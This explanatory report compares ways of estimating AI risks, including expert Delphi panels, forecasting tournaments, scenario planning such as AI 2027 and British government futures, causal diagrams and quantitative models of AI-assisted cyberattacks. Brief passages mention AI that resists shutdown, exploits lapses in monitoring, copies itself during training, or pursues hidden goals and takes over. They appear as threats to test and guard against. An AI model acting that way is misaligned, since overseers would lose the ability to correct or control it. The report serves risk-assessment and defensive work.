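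Pragmatic mitigations lowered the average severity of every risk, by between 0.36 and 0.53 points. Five risks still had a more than 10% chance of catastrophe. Dangerous capabilities, environmental harm, and weapons and cyberattacks were at 12% each, while power centralisation and the combined category of inequality and unemployment were at 11% each. None of the 24 risks fell below 5%. In their comments, experts attributed some of the remaining risk to economics. One wrote that the companies developing AI are often the best placed to capture its benefits, which is hard to reverse by technical means.

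Competitive dynamics fell by ten percentage points and misaligned AI by eight. Safeguards may work best against these risks, but Saeri and colleagues point out that a risk that starts high also has further to fall, and their design cannot separate the two explanations. They also deliberately kept the description of the second future brief, so one expert may have pictured a few voluntary standards and another a strict licensing law.

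The experts also rated AI users and the affected public as the most vulnerable groups, and companies that supply computing power and data as the least vulnerable. Among sectors, they rated information, finance and national security as the most vulnerable. They assigned most of the responsibility for addressing the risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies.

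### The chance of at least one catastrophe

Eighteen risks have a forecast probability of 10% or more. These forecasts alone can't show whether something terrible is nearly certain to happen by 2030, because that depends on how the risks are related, which the study did not measure.

Take 18 risks at exactly 10% each. If they are independent, so that the occurrence of one has no bearing on the others, the chance of escaping all of them is 0.9 multiplied by itself 18 times, and

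P(at least one) = 1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%

If the categories overlap completely, so that any catastrophe counts under all 18, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 10%, the same as for each category. With unequal risks, it would equal the largest risk, which is 21.5% in the study.

A shared cause gives something in between. Say there is a 20% chance of a reckless international race to build AI. If the race happens, each of the 18 catastrophes has a 42% chance, and if it doesn't, each has a 2% chance. Every risk still comes to 10% overall, because 0.2 × 0.42 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.10. But if the risks are otherwise independent, the chance of at least one is

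0.2 × (1 − 0.58¹⁸) + 0.8 × (1 − 0.98¹⁸) ≈ 44%

Nor is 85% a ceiling. If one catastrophe tended to occur instead of another, the figure could be higher still.

Saeri and colleagues state that they did not assess this joint probability. They say that catastrophes are probably correlated and caution against reading the 18 results as a high chance of at least one. At least two of the categories overlap, because a biological weapon made with AI help fits both. Combining the numbers is also difficult because different groups of people supplied them, so the result would not represent the belief of any one person or panel.

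### Asking how one event changes another

In cross-impact analysis, experts supply the missing information by estimating how likely each event is by itself, and then how likely it would be if each of the others, taken one at a time, had happened.

Suppose an expert thinks there is a 30% chance that a rival releases a much stronger model this year, and a 20% chance that the expert's own company cuts its safety tests short. The expert also thinks the company's chance of cutting its tests short rises to 50% if the rival releases the model. The chance of both events is therefore 0.3 × 0.5 = 15%. If the company cuts its tests short, the chance that the rival has released its model must then be 0.15 ÷ 0.20 = 75%. An expert who puts that last chance at 40% has contradicted the earlier estimates.

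Analysts use software to look for such contradictions, usually by simulating many possible futures. They can then map which events are most closely linked and generate likely scenarios. They can also change one estimate and rerun the analysis to find which events most affect the result. A company might do this to see how releasing a model would affect its competitors' plans.

The number of questions grows quickly with the number of risks. For 24 risks, each expert would have to make 24 estimates for single events and 552 conditional estimates (24 × 23), and Saeri and colleagues were already worried about overburdening their panel. Koessler and Schuett found theoretical arguments for the method's accuracy but no empirical studies of it. They also caution that the simulations concentrate on the most likely futures and may neglect extreme ones, a serious drawback when studying catastrophes.

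Their example of cross-impact analysis applied to AI is a survey by Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*. The researchers divided the future of AI into 14 dimensions, such as the speed of progress and the kind of organisation that develops high-level AI first. Each dimension had three or four possible conditions, which makes over 15 million combinations. They collected 79 surveys on how likely each condition was and 42 on its impact. They averaged the scores for each pair of conditions and used a clustering algorithm to sort 1,120 pairs into four groups, which they wrote up as four futures.

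In one future, countries turn inward and AI develops slowly. In another, large companies advance AI quickly and gain power as states lose it. In a third, many limited AI systems interact in ways that nobody planned. In the fourth, AI capability jumps suddenly in a non-Western country during an arms race. Kilian and colleagues rated this last scenario the least likely and the most harmful.

The method used by Kilian and colleagues probably doesn't count as cross-impact analysis. They call it general morphological analysis, and they told participants to rate every condition independently, so nobody estimated how one would affect another. As a result, participants gave advanced AI a likelihood of 42% within 20 years, 66% in 20 to 40 years and 43% after more than 40 years, which adds up to 151% even though only one of these can be right. Averaging the scores for pairs of conditions causes another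 problem. Human-level AI scored 51% and a competitive race to build it scored 55%, so the pair received 53%, even though the likelihood of both happening can't exceed 51%. Kilian and colleagues say they wanted to lay out plausible futures, not predict one. Their results are useful for that purpose, but they don't provide the correlations that the Delphi study lacks.

### How far to trust the Delphi estimates

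Saeri and colleagues chose specialists in AI risk for the panel rather than people with a record of accurate forecasts, because general forecasters lack the knowledge to tell 24 technical risks apart. They accept that this choice may make the probabilities less reliable. Koessler and Schuett had advised companies to involve outside forecasters with strong records.

People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may also be more worried than their colleagues. The researchers invited 826 experts by email or on a colleague's nomination, and 163 of them took part. The other participants came through a public sign-up form or professional networks. Experts rated only the risks in their own fields, which they may have chosen out of concern about those risks.

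The study includes a partial check on this last problem. All the experts saw all 24 risks and chose up to three that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 26.8%, and power centralisation second, with 23.5%, which fits the severity ratings fairly well. Overreliance on AI was an exception, ranking eighth as a concern but twentieth by severity. But this check compares the experts with one another, so it wouldn't reveal a bias they all share.

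The severity scale is a bigger problem for using the word "catastrophe". An outcome reaches level 5 with either a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which are equally bad only if one death counts the same as a $100,000 loss. A loss of $100 billion is about a thousandth of the world's yearly output, yet it is on the same level as global economic collapse. Saeri and colleagues first set the threshold at $10 billion, then raised it because some of the risks already do more damage than that every year. An expert who added up five years of such losses would be at least halfway to the new threshold before considering anything unprecedented. The forecast of a 21% chance of catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks may therefore partly reflect very expensive cybercrime.

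The researchers reply that they tested the scale on six experts, who thought aloud as they filled it in. They say some imprecision is unavoidable when a single scale covers 24 risks, and suggest a separate Delphi study to agree on the levels. They treat 10% as a convenient reference point and warn that small changes to the scale could move individual risks across it. The count of 18 is therefore less reliable than the finding that the panel saw a substantial chance of very large harm from many sources.

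Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower probabilities, between 0.01% and 0.35%, for an AI catastrophe by 2030. Saeri and colleagues respond that the definitions differ, since one tournament required 800 million deaths rather than the Delphi panel's one million. That must explain much of the gap, especially as the panel could also count financial losses. It may not explain all of it, because earlier research found that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of accurate forecasts) do. The researchers add that their results agree with forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude, but this is weak support because an estimate of 10% would agree with one of 1% by that standard.

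### Checking forecasts against events

The gap between specialists and superforecasters is far wider over longer periods. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The worried group, all specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Nobody can score these forecasts yet, but specialists and superforecasters can be compared on questions that have since been settled.

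The best evidence comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 specialists and superforecasters made predictions in 2022 and tried to persuade one another. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers.

Both groups underestimated AI progress. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and specialists 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists 24.6%.

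On the climate questions, however, superforecasters were more accurate than specialists. For example, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and specialists $3.50. The specialists may have expected faster change in both fields, which made them more accurate in only one of them. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The Delphi panel's lack of forecasting records is therefore a weaker objection than it first appears, at least for near-term questions.

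The group's median forecast was far more accurate than a typical individual's, which supports the general idea behind a Delphi panel. Individuals also did worse than two crude rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The no-change rule did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. For the same reason, a rule that always predicted no AI catastrophe would score well every year until one happened.

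*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) proposes frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, with a running record of how accurate specialists, superforecasters and prediction markets are. Tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence research agency from 2011 to 2015 showed that such records can identify unusually good forecasters. But they may not settle disputes about catastrophe. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the short-run questions was almost uncorrelated with their views on long-run risk, so choosing the best short-run forecasters would not have favoured either those who were more worried or those who were less so.

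The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a three-year panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, described in *Introducing LEAP*. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) repeated a summer 2025 question about AI's effect on society by 2040 to track how opinions change. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked about a catastrophe directly caused by AI that kills more than 10% of the world's population, and separately about a smaller harmful event and losses from cybercrime. The Delphi scale put deaths and money on the same level, which separate questions avoid.

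More of the 2022 tournament's questions resolve in 2030, when the Delphi panel's five-year period also ends. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists gave it 9%.

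## Scenario analysis and causal diagrams

The Delphi panel put the chance of a catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks at 21%. Analysts have to write down the sequence of events to see what an attacker would do first and where someone could stop them, because the estimate doesn't include those details.

A scenario describes a sequence of events that leads from a starting condition to an outcome, which can be mild. For example, a scenario about AI-assisted cyberattacks might begin with a criminal gang paying for a chatbot and end with a few hundred reset passwords. "Cyberattacks" alone is a category. "There is a 5% chance that an AI-assisted attack blacks out a European capital by 2030" is a forecast, and it covers any way the attackers might get in. "AI destroys the world's power supply" is a worst-case story, which is chosen for its terrible ending and omits the events that lead to it.

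Planners use "scenario" to mean a whole future, such as a world in which three companies own all the best AI, while safety engineers use it to mean a single accident or attack. Touzet and colleagues use it in the engineers' sense. They want a scenario to include the hazard that starts it, the conditions that must already be in place, the events in causal order, the points where a safeguard may work or fail, and the final harm.

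### From driving forces to futures

Scenario planners reason forward, beginning with a question and a date, such as how criminals might use AI in 2030. They then choose driving forces, the events and trends that will shape the answer. For the AI market, Koessler and Schuett suggest the number of companies, whether they release their models openly, and how governments regulate them. The most useful forces are both important and uncertain. A trend that everyone expects to continue will be the same in every scenario, so it doesn't help distinguish them.

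The planners then combine the forces. Two forces with two extremes each make a scenario matrix of four futures, as in this invented example.

| | A few companies control the best models | Anyone can download models nearly as good |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fast progress | One or two firms own AI that can do most office work. Governments depend on them, and a thief who copied a model would gain a great deal. | Very capable AI runs on private computers. Criminals have much the same tools as defenders, and nobody can recall a dangerous model. |
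| Slow progress | AI remains a service that people rent. Providers can see and ban many of those who misuse it. | Models improve little but spread everywhere. Fraud becomes cheap, though defenders have time to adapt. |

The next step is to write a story for each cell. The story for the top-right cell might be that a laboratory publishes a model in 2028 that finds software flaws by itself, and within a month several gangs have removed its safeguards. The group reads the story and looks for risks. In this one, small hospitals would probably be harmed first because they are slow to update their software.

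Finally, the group chooses early warning signs that the world is heading for a particular cell. One sign for the right-hand column is that free models trail the best paid ones by fewer months than before. Koessler and Schuett advise companies to repeat the exercise for periods from a few months to several years. They also want separate scenarios for emergencies, such as a stolen model or one that escapes onto the internet.

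The matrix is most useful for testing plans. Suppose a developer intends to catch criminals by monitoring the accounts on its own servers. This could work in the left-hand column, but in the right-hand one the criminals run the model on their own computer, where the developer can't monitor them. An electricity company that trains its staff to run the grid by hand, however, is better off in all four futures.

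Convergence Analysis, a research group that promotes scenario planning for AI, argues for this kind of test because forecasting AI has gone badly. Experts disagree widely, and their answers change with the wording of the question, so a plan built on one forecast is fragile. The group also recommends examining forces together, because the effect of one can depend on another. For example, fast progress might be welcome if AI systems are easy to align with human goals, but disastrous if they aren't.

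Convergence Analysis also asks planners to write "theories of victory", which are accounts of how the world avoids a catastrophe. In a good one, the risk should keep falling rather than settle at a low level, because even a constant 1% chance of catastrophe each year amounts to about a 63% chance over a century (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

### The British government's five futures

Britain's Government Office for Science, which advises ministers, has run the exercise on a larger scale. It built its first set of AI scenarios in 2023 with more than 70 experts. Its *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) explains the method and updates the scenarios.

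The 2023 British team chose five uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who has access to it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how countries get along. Two extremes for each gave 2⁵ = 32 possible futures, which were too many to write up. The team checked every extreme against every other and discarded combinations that made no sense together. Ruling out a single pair removes eight of the 32 futures, because the other three uncertainties could still go either way. Thirteen futures remained, and the experts voted for the five they thought most varied and informative. Kilian and colleagues had also used morphological analysis, but their participants scored each condition separately. The British team judged whether the conditions could occur together, which is harder but more useful.

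For the 2026 version, the office treated job losses as a sixth uncertainty and rewrote everything. It also added a scenario called Augmented Growth to give a better balance of risks and opportunities.

| Scenario | AI's abilities by 2030 | What else happens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slow Burn | Better than humans at a minority of cognitive tasks | Cautious use, few job losses, most harms contained |
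| Open Frontier | The same | Free models nearly match the best, and misuse spreads |
| Augmented Growth | Equal to most humans at most cognitive tasks | An economic boom in which people still supervise most work |
| Transformation Economy | The same | Mass job losses, with the profits going largely abroad |
| Take-Off | Better than experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | An arms race, and AI with hidden goals running critical systems |

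The scenarios leave out anything the British government might do, so a department can test its own policies against them. For example, a retraining scheme designed for the gradual changes in Slow Burn might be overwhelmed in Transformation Economy. The office gives no probabilities and says that the real future will mix elements of several scenarios.

None of the five scenarios combines the fastest progress with wide access (the top right cell of the matrix above), so a policy that would fail only under those conditions would pass all five tests.

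Slow Burn and Open Frontier, at the slow end of the five scenarios, were also out of date on mathematics within four months of their publication in June 2026. In both, AI in 2030 supports scientists but is still poor at producing new insights. Todd (2026) recounts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that by October AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics. Progress could still stall in other sciences.

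The office generally assumes that people will use AI more as it becomes more capable, but acknowledges that this may be wrong if the public distrusts AI or computing power runs short.

### One attack in four diagrams

A scenario that describes a whole future is too broad to show where a safeguard belongs, so engineers draw diagrams of single chains of events. For example, a gang might use an AI model to write phishing emails, which trick people into giving away their passwords, and send them to an electricity company's staff.

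An event tree starts from a trigger and works forward through yes-or-no questions. Touzet and colleagues sketch one that starts when a developer releases, without adequate safeguards, a model that can devise very convincing phishing schemes.

| Question | If no | If yes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does anyone adapt the model for attacks? | Nothing happens | Go to the next question |
| Do the emails get past the company's defences? | The attack fails | Go to the next question |
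| Do the attackers reach the controls of the grid? | Minor disruption | Blackout |

Only one of the four endings is a blackout, and each question marks a point where someone can intervene. The developer can act at the first, the company's security staff at the second and its network engineers at the third. Analysts can turn the tree into a risk model by attaching numbers to the branches. But the tree covers only what follows from the chosen trigger, so it leaves out other ways a gang could break in.

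A fault tree starts from the harm and works backward to its causes, joining them with AND and OR. For the blackout to happen, the attackers must get into the office network AND that network must connect to the grid's controls AND the staff must be unable to restore power quickly by hand. The attackers might get in because an employee gives away a password OR the company hasn't fixed a flaw in its software OR somebody takes a bribe.

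From this, engineers work out the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that are enough to cause the harm. Here there are three, one for each way in:

- password, connected networks, no manual recovery
- software flaw, connected networks, no manual recovery
- bribe, connected networks, no manual recovery

All three routes include the connection between the networks, so removing it blocks them all, while a better email filter blocks only one. The event tree begins with phishing, so someone who had drawn only that tree might well have bought the filter. Engineers often combine the two kinds of tree, using the event tree to lay out the sequence and a fault tree under each question to work out how that safeguard could fail.

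A fishbone diagram also works backward, but more loosely. The harm is the head of the fish, and the bones are categories of causes, such as people, equipment, methods and management. The group keeps asking "why?" along each bone until the answers stop being useful. Under "people", an employee trusted the email because it mentioned a real meeting, and the gang knew about the meeting because his calendar was public. Under "management", the networks were connected because engineers wanted to work from home and nobody was responsible for refusing.

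A fishbone diagram has no AND or OR gates, so it can't show which causes are enough together. However, it takes little time to draw and can include habits and budgets, which are awkward to represent as yes-or-no events. Each bone is a category of causes, and a group with no bone for suppliers may never ask about them. A risk taxonomy can provide the categories. Koessler and Schuett also suggest using the method to plan tests of a model that might try to avoid being shut down. For instance, a group could ask whether researchers ever stop watching the model, such as during a change of shift.

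A bow-tie diagram has one event in the middle, with causes on the left and consequences on the right, and makes it easy to spot a cause with no barrier in front of it. Here the event is attackers entering the office network. Barriers on the left could prevent it, such as a second login code that makes a stolen password useless, or the developer's power to suspend the gang's account. Barriers on the right limit the damage, such as separate networks and staff who can run the grid by hand.

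More careful bow-tie diagrams also show what could weaken each barrier. Suspending the account achieves nothing if the gang switches to a downloaded model, and a contractor's laptop can reconnect networks that engineers had separated. Koessler and Schuett apply the bow-tie to a model that copies itself during training. Requiring several people to approve access is a barrier before the event, and an automatic search for copies is one after it. They warn that some of these diagrams need good protection because an attacker could use them to find the gaps.

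### Where the chain turns back on itself

All four diagrams run in one direction, from causes to consequences, but in phishing the consequences often feed back into the causes. Touzet and colleagues point out that attackers whose first hundred attempts fail use what they learned to design the next one. An analyst who treated every email as an independent attempt with the same chance of success would underestimate the danger.

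Diagrams can also make barriers look more independent than they are. If the electricity company uses the same AI model to filter its email and monitor its network, a trick that fools the model may get past both barriers.

Races between developers are even harder to draw. Suppose two companies each test their new models for 12 weeks, then take turns cutting their testing to one week less than their rival's. The first cuts to 11 weeks, the second to 10, and after ten cuts one company is testing for two weeks. No single cut is large, and no component has failed. On a fishbone diagram for "too little testing", one cause would be "our rival tested less", which would itself be caused by "we tested less", so the causes would form a loop.

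Koessler and Schuett advise against using the fishbone or the bow-tie for competitive dynamics. A causal map is better because its arrows can form a loop, though it doesn't show how quickly the feedback occurs. Systems-based methods also examine how competitors' decisions interact when nothing has failed.

### AI 2027

Some forecasters describe one future in great detail instead of several in outline. The best-known example for AI, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), follows a fictional company called OpenBrain. Its AI agents are clumsy in mid-2025, but during 2027 they take over all the company's coding and then develop into superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, one of the five authors, said they had found no good scenarios that tried to play events all the way through.

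AI 2027 draws on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out a crisis as companies or governments, and on comments from more than 100 people. Its authors wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped it and started again. In the first ending, the race continues and AI takes over. They later added a more hopeful branch in which the developers slow down. They said they aimed for predictive accuracy, so their scenario, unlike the British ones, should be judged as a forecast.

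One reason to take the attempt seriously is that Kokotajlo had done it before. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he wrote a scenario that included American limits on chip exports and AI training runs costing $100 million, though he also got many things wrong.

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) checks the group's own scenario against events and puts progress on the measurable predictions at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

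| Prediction for 2025 | Outcome |
| --- | --- |
| The best score on a standard coding test rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| The leading company has yearly revenue of $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| The leading company is worth $500 billion in June | Reached by October |
| Rivals trail the leader by 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months among the top American companies |

The 65% is an average by category, used because seven of the 15 numerical predictions concerned computing power. A plain average of the predictions gives 75%. By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, had raised their estimate to between 70% and 90%. They also recorded a clear miss, since there was no sign that the Chinese government had combined its companies' AI projects by mid-2026, as it does in the story. Todd, an outside observer, judges the scenario one of the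 most accurate forecasts of the period. Its forecast of $38 billion a year for the largest AI company in September 2026 was too low, as Anthropic was then earning about $65 billion.

The expected dates moved later over 2025 and have since moved earlier. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo brought forward his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. He defines fully automated coding as the point where an AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. The August revision moved the dates slightly earlier again.

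The year in the title of *AI 2027* was the single most likely year, but many readers took it as a firm prediction. The most likely year can be well before the median. Suppose an event has a 20% chance of happening in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 10% in 2030, with the rest spread over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2030. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* criticizes newspaper reports about the revised dates for substantial errors. Several compared the old most likely year with a new median, which made the change look larger than it was.

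This record is good, but it covers the part of the scenario that was easier to predict. Some of the passages the authors marked as correct described things that were already true at publication. Revenue and test scores can also be extrapolated from past trends, but there is no such trend for the leap to superintelligence or the loss of control. A scenario could therefore be right about 2025 and 2026 but wrong about all the later events that make it alarming.

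### Whether a scenario has to come true

Koessler and Schuett, drawing on the international standard for risk assessment techniques, report little evidence that the futures described in scenario analysis occur. This is partly because each added detail makes a scenario less likely. If a scenario has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the ones before, the whole scenario has a chance of 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

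Each added detail makes a scenario easier to picture, and people tend to judge how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind. Touzet and colleagues warn that experts do this too, particularly with events that are vivid or recent. Scott Alexander, a popular blogger, rewrote the *AI 2027* team's material to make it engaging. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance read the scenario, but attention like this isn't evidence that the scenario is likely. The *AI 2027* team has since published a proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040, which probably has a larger audience because of the earlier scenario.

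The results also depend on who takes part. Koessler and Schuett note that scenario analysis has no rule for choosing or combining the driving forces. A group of economists and a group of security researchers could therefore produce quite different matrices. In the British exercise, a vote reduced 13 futures to five, and other voters might have kept the one with fast progress and wide access. Recruiting people from more fields helps, but they may still all overlook the same thing.

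The usual reply is that scenarios are meant to test plans, not to predict. A plan that holds up in five very different futures is safer than one designed for a single expected future, even if none of the five comes true exactly. This seems right for the British scenarios and the work of Convergence Analysis. It is a weaker defence of *AI 2027*, which aimed to be accurate, though it also aimed to reveal questions nobody had asked by telling a complete story.

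This reply has limits even for the British scenarios. Scenarios have to span the range of what might happen, and AI progress in mathematics has already exceeded the slow end of the British set. Ziosi and colleagues noted that many harms appear only once a model is in wide use, so scenario writers may not yet know what to include.

Plans also rarely succeed in every scenario. If a government can afford either tighter security at a few large AI companies or better defences for thousands of hospitals and utilities, the matrix shows that the first does more in the left-hand column and the second does more in the right. To choose between them, the government still needs some idea of how likely the scenarios in each column are.

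## Quantitative risk models

A scenario becomes a risk model once its steps have estimates of likelihood and harm. For cyberattacks, the result might be an estimate of the average yearly damage from one kind of attack, and how much of that damage AI adds. In December 2025, SaferAI published three papers on producing such estimates. Touzet and colleagues made the general case for them. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) set out a six-step method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied it to nine kinds of attack.

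### Four factors

For harm that people cause deliberately, the method multiplies four factors:

Expected damage per year = actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × damage per success

Here is an invented example, in which criminal groups break into companies and demand money.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Criminal groups | 200 | 300 | × 1.5 |
| Attempts per group per year | 5 | 8 | × 1.6 |
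| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 2% | 3% | × 1.5 |
| Damage per success | $1 million | $1.2 million | × 1.2 |
| Expected damage per year | $20 million | $86.4 million | × 4.32 |

Without AI, 1,000 attempts lead to 20 successes, compared with 72 successes from 2,400 attempts with AI. The damage is more than four times as large, though no single factor has doubled. The extra $66.4 million in damage comes from uplift, the increase in attackers' reach or success from using AI.

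AI can affect each factor for a different reason. Easier attacks attract more groups, and faster ones let each group try more often. A test of an AI system's hacking skill mainly concerns the third factor, so a company that relied only on such a test would see a 50% increase and miss the effects on the other factors.

The total also includes attacks that are individually small. Cybercrime does its damage through many separate incidents, whereas companies' safety frameworks typically focus on single events that cause large-scale harm, as GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* points out.

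### The six steps

1. Choose the scenarios.
2. Break each scenario into factors and steps.
3. Estimate the risk without AI, which is called the baseline.
4. Choose indicators of what an AI system can do, such as test scores.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system with a given score.
6. Combine the answers into a range for the total.

The first step relies mainly on taxonomies. The SaferAI team classified attackers on a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND, which runs from hobbyists to the most capable states. They took targets from official American and British lists of critical sectors, and attack methods from a study of real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. Combining the three classifications gave 560 possible scenarios.

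The team then removed combinations that were unrealistic, such as hobbyists attacking a well-guarded defence site, and those that nearly repeated another. They favoured attacks that have been common in the past and kept only those in which they expected AI to make a real difference, which left nine. This procedure makes it clear what the team left out, which is an advantage over picking scenarios from memory, but it favours familiar attacks. It would probably have excluded an AI agent that attacks self-driving cars on its own. Murray and colleagues think this is acceptable for the next 12 months, because new kinds of attack are likely to be a small part of the total over that time.

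The second step splits the chance of success into stages, using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' objectives into 14 types. Finer stages are easier to match to a test and show where a defence would help most. But splitting "getting in" into three named routes leaves out any route that nobody has listed, which an expert could allow for when estimating the chance of getting in as a whole. Experts may also picture different attacks when they estimate the separate pieces, so the combined figure may not describe any possible attack.

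The baseline comes from crime statistics, security companies' reports and case studies, mostly from before criminals used AI widely. These data are poor because attackers rarely report their failures and victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations, so an outside expert reviewed each baseline. To test whether a reviewer would notice mistakes, the team changed three of the 12 probabilities in one model and rewrote the reasons to match. The reviewer's comments on all three were closer to the original values than to the altered ones. However, the team had warned him that some values might be false. His only comment on one figure, raised from 70% to 90%, was that the estimates felt a little high.

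Trials that compare attackers with and without AI would provide the most direct evidence for the fourth step. They are expensive, apply only to the AI system tested, and are hardly possible for state espionage. The team instead used benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored tasks.

They then asked experts to suppose that a certain task was the hardest an AI system could reliably solve, and to estimate each factor if attackers had full use of that system. An expert might put the attackers' chance of success at 2% if the system could solve only an easy task, 3% if it could solve a harder one and 6% if it could solve the hardest. When a new AI system comes out, anyone can look up its benchmark score and read off the estimate without gathering the experts again. This is the method's main attraction, and it depends on the benchmark still having tasks that the new system can't do.

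### Networks and simulations

The team combined the answers using a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each box stands for an event or quantity and an arrow from one box to another means that the first affects how likely the second is. In a simple example, one arrow runs from the benchmark score to the chance of getting into a company's network, and another runs from there to the chance of reaching its files. If someone changes the score, the computer recalculates both chances.

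The network also shows how the steps combine. If attackers must complete two steps, their chance of success is the product of the chances for each step. If they can try two independent routes, with 20% and 10% chances of success, and either is enough, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 28%. If they can try only one, their chance of success is that of the route they choose.

A single figure would hide the experts' uncertainty, so each expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess, and states how confident they are that the truth lies within that range. The team turns these answers into a curve that shows how likely the expert considers each value. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer picks a random value for each factor, with likelier values coming up more often, calculates the total expected damage, and repeats this thousands of times.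 If 1,000 of 10,000 totals exceed $150 million, the model gives a 10% chance that the expected damage is above that amount.

This is more accurate than multiplying the best guesses, because ranges are often lopsided. For quantities such as the number of criminal groups, the team uses a curve with the mean

μ = (a + 4m + b) / 6

where *a* is the lowest possible value, *m* the most likely and *b* the highest. With 100, 300 and 1,100 groups, the mean is 400, a third more than the best guess. If three independent factors were all lopsided to this degree, multiplying the best guesses would give less than half the expected damage, since (4/3)³ ≈ 2.4.

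The computer also takes all the values in one run from the same expert. Say one expert expects 100 groups with a 2% chance of success each, and another expects 1,000 groups with a 10% chance. The first expects 2 successes and the second expects 100, for an average of 51. Averaging each factor separately gives 550 groups with a 6% chance, or 33 successes. This figure is lower because it ignores that the expert who expects more groups also expects each to have a higher chance of success.

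The resulting range describes uncertainty about the yearly average, not how much losses may vary from year to year. As in the ferry example, frequent small losses and a rare disaster can have the same average, so a model of the average does not distinguish between them, though Kaplan and Garrick's curve would.

### When one step makes the next more likely

If an attack has three independent steps, and each succeeds against 10% of companies, the whole attack succeeds against 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of them.

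But the steps may succeed for the same reason. For example, a tenth of companies might have nobody in charge of security, and all three steps might always work against those companies and never against the others. Each step would still succeed against 10% of companies, but so would the whole attack, making its success 100 times as likely as in the first calculation. Most real cases are probably somewhere in between. If each step has an 82% chance of working against the companies with nobody in charge of security and a 2% chance against the rest, the average for each step is still 10%, and the whole attack succeeds about 5.5% of the time.

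Murray and colleagues deal with this by asking experts to estimate the chance of each step given that the attackers have completed the previous one. In the extreme case, the answers would be 10%, 100% and 100%, which multiply to the correct 10%. This works if the experts fully account for what the earlier success implies about the victim, which is hard to do across dozens of estimates.

The models also omit other links. More people would presumably attempt an attack that succeeds more often, but the team did not measure how the number of actors changes with the chance of success. Losses are also linked across victims, because one flaw in widely used software can expose thousands of companies at once. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, says any model of cyber losses has to account for features including dependence between losses, their accumulation and a small number of extremely large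 ones. The SaferAI team acknowledges that its method probably underestimates the total where rare, enormous losses matter most, and recommends modelling those losses separately.

### Nine models of cyberattacks

Published models of this kind are rare. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* covers one type of attack in depth, malicious programs that spread by themselves and destroy data. SaferAI's nine models cover a wider range of attacks. The last column compares the baseline with the expected damage if attackers had the best AI of about October 2025.

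| Attack | Attackers' level (1 to 5) | Target | Expected damage with AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phishing | 1 | Organisations with money or data | Higher, by the largest ratio |
| Data theft and extortion | 2 | The same | Higher |
| Stealing logins to sell | 2 | The same | Higher |
| Flooding a service with traffic | 3 | The same | Higher |
| Ransomware | 3 | Small businesses | Higher |
| Ransomware | 3 | Large businesses | Lower |
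| Sabotage | 4 | Small infrastructure sites | Higher |
| Sabotage | 4 | Large infrastructure sites | Higher |
| Espionage | 5 | Governments and defence | Lower |

The team chose scenarios in which they expected AI to help, so the increase in seven of the nine is weaker evidence than it looks. The differences between the scenarios are more informative. AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse. None of the four factors was the main cause of the increases across all nine scenarios, and the number of attempts per actor was not the largest cause in any of them. When the team assumed an AI system that could do every task on the benchmarks, the expected damage rose well above the 2025 level.

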